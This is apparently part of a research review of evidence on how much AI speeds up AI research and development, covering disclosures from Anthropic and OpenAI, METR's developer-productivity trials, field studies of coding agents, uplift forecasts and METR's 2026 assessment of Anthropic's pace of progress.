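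Anthropic writes in its essay that Claude's judgement about which goals to choose still has large gaps. If so, by spring 2026 AI had helped less with research taste than with the parts of research that competitors could also speed up by buying an agent.

### Claude "leads" 26% of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic replaced its lines-of-code measure with a broader index of how far Claude has automated the company's AI research and development. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that the company would publish such measures regularly. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

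*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured how automated its model-development work was. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and grouped them into a tree of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind and how much AI took part, and separate Claude evaluators assigned a level of automation. They used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

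At AL4, the level called "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) repeats an example from Anthropic's account in which Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and asks an engineer whether to deploy it. More than 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at the level of collaboration or above, but none reached AL5.

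The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how abruptly the work changed, because a task counts fully once it reaches AL4 and not at all before. If a quarter of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have been enough to raise it to that level. The index also weights each task by human working time, so that a five-minute chore counts less than a month's project. But people spend fewer hours on a task as Claude takes it over, so the result depends on whether the weights reflect current hours or the hours the task would take without AI.

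Claude supplied much of the evidence about itself. Anthropic separated the evaluators from the model that gathered the information, which removes one source of error, but models from the same family may all tend to overrate what an AI did. Claude's 26% share of the work also doesn't show how much faster research moves. Leading a task that nobody was waiting for saves no time, while a smaller share of the work could remove a serious delay if it included the right tasks.

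### Agent labour at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports with the main title *Research acceleration*. The first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), measures agents mainly by how long they run. In mid-August, agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked.

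"Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The counts cover most but not all agent use. An hour of fruitless attempts adds as much running time as an hour of useful debugging, and agents can run in parallel, so 3.1 agent-workdays do not equal the work of three extra colleagues.

OpenAI also values this use at the prices that outside customers pay. The median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August used more than $600 worth a day, and one researcher in ten used more than $7,000 worth. By October the median was $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's account of the second report. That fourfold rise in about two months is in line with the monthly doubling in recent use that Emberson fitted to OpenAI's figures in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen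 (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached as much as $23,000 a day.

Spending on this scale shows that OpenAI's researchers find agents worth using. But it is a poor measure of results, because staff do not pay the bill and a model that does more work or costs more raises the figure whether or not it finishes the job. OpenAI therefore looked at what the agents did, using a list of research activities from Epoch AI to sort the text they produced into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs later grew notably too. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the output.

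Indirect signs suggest that agents are really helping OpenAI's researchers. Researchers posted fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical support, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers also ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, which allows more experiments with or without agents.

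The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day. OpenAI estimated that agents finished without human intervention 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

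EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, AI had begun to contribute research ideas at OpenAI by late 2026. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

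OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's median of four times the output would justify giving up 75% of the team. The gap between the answers mostly reflects the wording of the questions, so it doesn't show that Claude helps Anthropic more than twice as much as Codex helps OpenAI. Anthropic asked about a person's own output on familiar projects, while OpenAI asked people to part with colleagues, who also supply ideas, check results and know things that no agent has been told.

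Epoch AI made an outside estimate of output from OpenAI's public code repository for Codex, without asking staff. It followed 41 core contributors from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI, and Epoch AI added up the hours for each contributor each day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours.

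The comparison figure for a year earlier, 2.0%, is based on about two days out of 101. The figure for the last quarter of 2025, 1.0% of 578 days, is a more reliable baseline, and measured against it, almost all of the increase came in 2026. Epoch AI treats its result as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Codex is a product that helps with research, so faster work on it does not necessarily mean faster work on the models themselves.

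### What the figures imply about leads

The disclosures show that heavy use of AI arrived at several developers within about a year. The share of Google's code written by AI rose by half between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Anthropic's code output and the work on Codex both began rising sharply in early 2026, and agents at OpenAI began working more hours than people that summer. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, remarked that agent use took off at OpenAI in 2026 "like pretty much everyone else". This suggests that AI sped up the labs together, unless one lab's agents are much better than the others' or its staff use them much more skilfully.

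OpenAI may have been some months behind Anthropic in relying on AI. Code per engineer was already climbing at Anthropic in 2025, while the median OpenAI researcher still made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026. OpenAI's claim in October 2025 that nearly all its engineers used Codex is evidence against a delay, though engineers can use a tool without relying on it all day. Even if there was a delay, OpenAI's monthly doubling suggests that it was catching up quickly.

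None of these measures shows how fast a lab's models improved. The share of code written by AI doesn't, by itself, show how much more code a lab produces. If people write as much code by hand as before, an AI share of 50% means twice as much code in total, 80% means five times as much and 90% means ten times. If AI replaces human code line for line, even a share of 100% means no extra code. More code is also still several steps away from a better model. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its overall pace had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

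The definitions also differ too much to rank the labs. Anthropic's 76% success rate on open-ended problems and OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours both exclude work that needed human correction, and a model judged the results in both cases. But Anthropic sorts tasks by how vague they are, and OpenAI by how long they would take a person. Both labs also draw on frameworks from Epoch AI, but those results can't be compared either, because Anthropic grades tasks by their level of automation and OpenAI sorts agents' output by type of work. If both published the same index every few months, outsiders could at least see whether one was pulling ahead of the other.

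In the available record, labs that disclosed a higher share of AI-written code were not consistently ahead. In late 2024 Google reported more than 25% while Anthropic was in the low single digits, yet by the summer of 2026 Google was trying to catch up. Google's share had kept rising before the company slipped in the rankings, though it later recovered. MiniMax reported 80% three months before the date of Anthropic's figure, but its models were not at the frontier. OpenAI stayed among the leaders without making a code share its main measure. Anthropic's rise fits lead amplification, since its share and its standing went up together, but better models would lead staff to delegate more coding even if this did not speed up the next model.

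## Controlled trials of developer productivity

Nobody can observe the same programmer doing the same job both with and without AI, so the time it saves has to be estimated. In a survey, respondents guess how long the job would have taken without AI. Comparisons based on usage logs can be biased because people choose when to use AI. If they save it for easy jobs, those jobs finish quickly whether or not the tool helps. In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI. With enough people or tasks, the groups with and without AI are similar on average in skill and difficulty, so AI is the likely cause of any difference too large to be luck.

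### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions.

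Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they typically recorded their screens. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI prohibited.

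Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%. The 19% estimate is lower because it adjusts for task difficulty, since the tasks that allowed AI were by chance slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%, so they overstated their speed with AI by about half. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

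Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better. The projects were large and complex, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The models were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output.

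On tasks that allowed AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast. If METR had counted lines instead of timing tasks defined in advance, it would have reported a large gain from the same work.

The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people with unusually little to gain from them. Becker and colleagues wrote at the time that AI might substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and better models might soon help even the developers in the trial.

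### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. By February 2026, it had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the 47 new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These savings correspond to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast as without AI. Both intervals include no effect, so neither estimate by itself would establish a speed-up.

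METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the experiment was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

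One such omission can greatly reduce the measured saving. Suppose a developer submits eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, but holds back one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The trial would record a time saving of 5%, although AI would have saved 52% across all nine tasks.

METR had made the problem worse by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50. Timing tasks had also become harder because developers did other work while an agent ran. Some developers never finished tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. In its progress report for that month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models materially speed up developers, but that this way of running a trial had become unreliable.

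METR proposed several replacements, each with a weakness. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade developers to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but would bring back the artificial assignments METR had tried to avoid. Randomly assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would give developers less reason to hide tasks, but more would refuse to take part, and the experiment would need more people to detect the same effect.

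Surveys still give much higher figures than the trials. In METR's AI usage survey (2026), published in May, the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group it examined, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. In retrospect, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial that found a slowdown. The survey respondents and trial participants were mostly different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the trial gives good reason to doubt what people remember.

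### Earlier company trials

Earlier trials of weaker tools had found gains. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed third company tested a GPT-3.5 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as people typed (InfoQ, 2024). *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines the results for 4,867 developers and reports a 26% increase in completed tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. The comparison lasted seven months at Microsoft and four at Accenture, according to MIT Sloan. At the third company, everyone got Copilot within two months, some teams up to six weeks before others. In Google's internal trial, cited by Becker and colleagues, developers finished an assigned coding task 21% faster with AI.

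Differences between the studies explain much of the conflict with METR's slowdown. Assigned tasks are usually self-contained, so the model doesn't need information about a project's history. The largest speed-up that Becker and colleagues cite, 56%, came from an experiment in which developers built a very basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Experience matters too, since recent hires gained most in the company trials, while METR chose people who knew their code unusually well. The three companies also measured the number of completed tasks, which can rise if people merely split their work into smaller pieces.

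### Agents in everyday work

By 2026 researchers had trouble finding developers willing to go without AI, so they relied mostly on quasi-experiments. These use events such as a company's rollout of a new tool to build a comparison group without random assignment.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studies Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers direct by typed commands. It uses the records of engineers who never used either tool to estimate how many pull requests colleagues who used one in the second week of January 2026 would have merged without it. Over the next four months, the users merged 24% more than that estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a fall small enough to be chance.

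Everyone at Microsoft already had access to older AI tools, so the 24% is a gain over those tools, not over unaided work. Because users chose to adopt the agents, the figure may also reflect other differences between them and non-users. But when Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025, they found no effect, so the users had not already been improving faster than non-users. Microsoft employs all three researchers, sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

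In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told each engineer to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, comparing each one's output before and after they began using AI. Output rose about 12% when a developer first adopted the tools and reached 1.5 times its earlier level as they gained practice. The company came close to doubling its total output only in the tenth month.

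At most a fifth of the increase came from people working more days, and the additional pull requests were larger than before. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is some evidence that quality held up. The firm paid for unlimited use of AI, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

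Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) report in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that much of this extra code never reached users. They compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from code completion to agents that work unattended, recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (finished versions that users install). Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% but releases by 20%.

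Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that follows coding, such as review and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that human effort, which means that one can barely replace the other. In the formula economists use for labour and chips, this is a substitution parameter of −3, which allows much less substitution than the −0.2 considered earlier. With equal weights, unlimited AI output would raise the result of one stage by at most 26%, whereas at −0.2 it could multiply the result by up to 32. The 26% limit doesn't carry over directly to a lab, because review and experiments on chips are different bottlenecks. But forecasts of research speed depend heavily on this parameter, which nobody has measured for AI research.

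Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, reached a similar conclusion from the records of 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but reviewers took longer and sent more changes back for revision, so output rose by less than coding productivity.

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at an industrial company worked with and without an agent on two focus days. They completed no more tasks with the agent, worked no faster and produced solutions that functioned no better, partly because they had little experience with agents. Work with the agent matched or beat unaided work on both days in only one task, which involved writing highly repetitive code.

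The trial closest to research took place outside computing. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomised trial, begun in March 2026, of social scientists who had not adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code. After six months, the 400 had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

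Six months is short for a social science paper, so the additional projects may still lead to publications. The trial also measured the effect of offering an agent, which is weaker than the effect of using one. In the group with free access, 42% used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat more experiments or more code as more research.

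### Whether a slightly better model helps

Almost all these studies compare AI with no AI or with older tools. Whether AI amplifies a leading lab's advantage depends on how much more its model helps than the slightly weaker one a rival uses.

In June 2026, a US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the outage to compare 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

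This measure had little room to improve, because over 90% of pull requests were already merging within a week before Fable 5 appeared. In a sample, developers had merged 95% of their own pull requests themselves, so the rate is weak evidence of whether anyone else found the code good. Hua also estimated that, after ordinary model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

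Hua could therefore have missed a gain of several percent. A better model might also let people attempt harder work, which would leave the number of pull requests unchanged. But Hua's results are evidence against a large, immediate jump in routine output from one model generation to the next.

Other evidence is divided on whether newer models bring further gains. A study by He and colleagues found no clear extra gain after any of three model releases, although its records didn't show when individuals switched models. Demirer and colleagues report that the effects of AI tools followed the timing of major model launches, and that each new kind of tool added to the gain. Both findings could be right if smaller improvements change little until a model is good enough to support a new way of working. A lead of a few months might then matter greatly if it includes such an advance, but hardly at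 all otherwise.

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a one-day trial registered in August 2026, may provide a more direct test. It randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian technology company to no AI, Claude Haiku alone, or Haiku plus the stronger Sonnet and Opus models. Participants wrote code for an unpublished program, and hidden tests graded their work. No results appear to be public yet. The design may understate the value of the best model, because the researchers removed tasks that it could solve alone at the first attempt.

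### A trend in coding uplift

No single study settles how much AI speeds up coding, so forecasters have combined several. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) tried to use the evidence to estimate a trend in uplift at leading AI companies, where uplift is how many times faster people code with AI. They assume that uplift minus one, which is zero when AI makes no difference, doubles at regular intervals.

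Kokotajlo's central estimate at the time was a twofold uplift. He used the 1.04 from METR's follow-up as a rough lower bound, since METR thought its estimates were too low. The fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff was at the high end. He also considered a private estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI made all research labour 1.7 times as productive, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

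Kokotajlo's estimate of the growth rate is based mostly on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Part of the rise came from an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

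The last assumption is that the Automated Coder stage, when AI can replace the whole coding staff, begins at an uplift of 20. As uplift rises from 2 to 20, uplift minus one grows from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. At five months per doubling, the simple model reaches an uplift of 20 in May 2028. At 3.5 months per doubling, it would get there about half a year sooner.

Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate their uplift from AI, but argue that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration is growing. That holds only if staff inflate uplift minus one by a constant factor. The developers in METR's first trial also believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but their real speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overstated it by about half. If Anthropic's staff had overstated their speed by the same proportion throughout, their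 real uplift would have gone from 0.84 to 2.7. Uplift minus one would have started below zero, so it would have no doubling time. AI would still have become much more useful, but the surveys couldn't show how regularly.

### From faster coding to faster research

No trial has compared the staff of different AI labs, and few have involved machine learning research. Most measure how quickly someone completes a task or how many changes they merge, and neither is progress towards a better model. Writing code is only one of the activities that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts as AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers also have to work with ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a new method improved a model. It reports that AI agents did better than people on two-hour tasks in a benchmark of machine learning engineering, but had lower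 success rates on eight-hour ones.

The table below estimates how much a coding gain might raise a lab's overall pace. In the industry study *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026), tasks involving code took up 30% to 40% of the time on software projects, though the share at an AI lab could be higher or lower. The estimates apply Amdahl's law to both ends of that range, assuming AI helps only with coding.

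| Source of the coding figure | Coding speed with AI | Total pace if coding is 30% | Total pace if coding is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, first trial | 0.84 times | 0.95 times | 0.93 times |
| Becker and colleagues, new developers in the follow-up | 1.04 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| Becker and colleagues, returning developers in the follow-up | 1.22 times | 1.06 times | 1.08 times |
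| Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's estimate for August 2026 | 2 times | 1.18 times | 1.25 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own output, read as coding speed | 4 times | 1.29 times | 1.43 times |
| Lifland and colleagues, threshold for replacing programmers | 20 times | 1.40 times | 1.61 times |
| Instant coding | No limit | 1.43 times | 1.67 times |

If coding is 30% of the work, even instant coding would speed up the total pace by a factor of only 1.43, so Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 for all research labour is impossible under these assumptions. To reach 1.7, coding would have to take at least 41% of the time, or AI would have to speed up other work too. OpenAI's use of agents to monitor training runs suggests that AI does help outside coding, so the table probably understates its total effect in late 2026.

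The effect on the gap between labs is even smaller. Suppose the leader codes twice as fast with AI as without it, this speed gain doubles every five months, and a rival is four months behind on the same trend. The rival then codes about 1.57 times as fast as it would without AI. If coding is 30% of the work at both labs, the leader's research is only about 5% faster than the rival's, far below the 28% advantage that a year of capability scores could detect. By the time AI makes the leader's coding 20 times as fast, the research advantage it gets from coding falls to about 1%.

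## Assessments of a whole lab's pace of progress

A pace multiplier measures whether a lab's models are improving faster than before, which line counts and timed coding tasks can't show. It divides the lab's current rate of capability progress by its earlier rate, whatever the cause of the change. Two such assessments appeared within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own research. If both are right and measured the same thing, Anthropic is pulling away from Google DeepMind.

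### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny, METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, together doing about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the data included staff surveys and scores for unreleased models, but that METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

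*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to assess its pace of progress. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic had reasons to want either a high or a low figure, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei, in an essay of 12 September, was urging the industry to slow down.

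Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version leaves out important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and a table in the report lists what METR saw but could not describe. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

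Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes rivals could use what it knows, so it expects spillover and is trying to prevent it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public part of the report contains only the case METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI helping to build better AI.) That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement here more than it would like.

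### From 15 to 29 points a year

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls AECI. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it between March 2024 and October 2025, and have gained about 29 a year since then. METR estimates that the recent pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it could be from about 22 to 42 points a year.

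That interval covers the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. When METR varied its analysis choices, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It was 1.4 with models from all developers included, which METR says could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the recent pace is still about 29 points a year, a ratio of 1.4 puts the earlier pace at about 21, not 15. Part of Anthropic's acceleration would then have only brought it up to the pace other labs already had.

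The estimate also depends on recent internal models that the public has never used. Without them, Mowshowitz concedes, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes that argument much harder to defend. But dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, that two of the internal models share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. These two are probably versions of the same underlying models as the public ones, so they add less independent evidence than separate models would.

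dprkay redrew METR's chart with other trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Researchers need time to learn to use a better model, so dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after the first internal version of Mythos Preview, which gave 1.69. Without the Mythos models, the rest gained almost 35 points a year. That can't last, because they would soon overtake the Mythos line. dprkay suspects that the smaller models were catching up by distillation, learning from Mythos's outputs. On this reading Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled only recently, and for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times the old one.

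One year of scores is too little data to show whether the new trend is straight or still steepening. If the pace had risen evenly from 22 to 36 points a year over those twelve months, the average would still be 29, and the score halfway through the year would be less than two points below the straight line. That is within the error of about three points on a typical score. The scores alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a feedback loop from a new training method.

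The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd couldn't find a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's, but guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the recent movement in Epoch AI's. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. But a lab that concentrates on coding agents will also look faster on an index with many coding tasks. Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks in its index, which makes recent gains harder to measure. The tasks also all have clear answers, unlike much of real research.

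METR's overall judgement is slightly looser than the index. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it was apparently not unanimous.

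### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. Its main reasons for the figure are redacted. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

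Hiring is one alternative explanation. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. But AI labs were already hiring fast before October 2025, and steady growth in staff would only have kept up the old pace of progress. Hiring would explain an acceleration if staff growth sped up or if the new hires were unusually good. Another quoted researcher favoured a different non-AI cause, which Anthropic redacted.

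Lifland and colleagues used the 80% to calculate their figure of 1.7. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace of 1, and 80% of that increase is about 0.7, which they added to the old pace. The same calculation gives quite different results for the other estimates.

| How the pace was estimated | Pace multiplier | Due to AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.1 |
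| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 | 1.5 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 | 1.6 |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 2.5 |

If AI caused only half of the increase, the main estimate would give 1.45.

The 80% is also hard to reconcile with a straight line. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI dominates now. In one of their calculations, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If the total stayed at 1.9 throughout, the contribution of everything else must have fallen from a factor of about 1.6 to about 1.1 in six months, almost exactly cancelling the growth in AI's contribution. This is possible, since a new training method gives its largest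 gains early, as Amodei argued about reasoning models, and AI could have taken over as those gains ran out. But it would be a convenient coincidence, which isn't needed if the pace rose during 2026, as in dprkay's version, or if AI's share is smaller.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Whether the figure reaches two matters for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that automation, rather than faster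 growth in compute or other inputs, is responsible.

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had produced a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could easily have taken that to mean a factor of 1.3. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

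METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A few days before the review was published, Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

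Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold, but the wording makes this debatable. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If such a stretch was faster than the average, the baseline should be higher and the ratio lower. On the other hand, Anthropic's engineers used Claude Code for much of 2025, so AI may already have raised METR's baseline, in which case the ratio to a period without AI would be higher. The second condition also requires only that automation be a plausible explanation. Cotra's view is reasonable on that reading, but a factor of 1.7 would be too low if AI by itself had to double the pace.

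### Google DeepMind's steady slope

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about its own lab. It finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that the whole process from idea to finished model has not become much faster. It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

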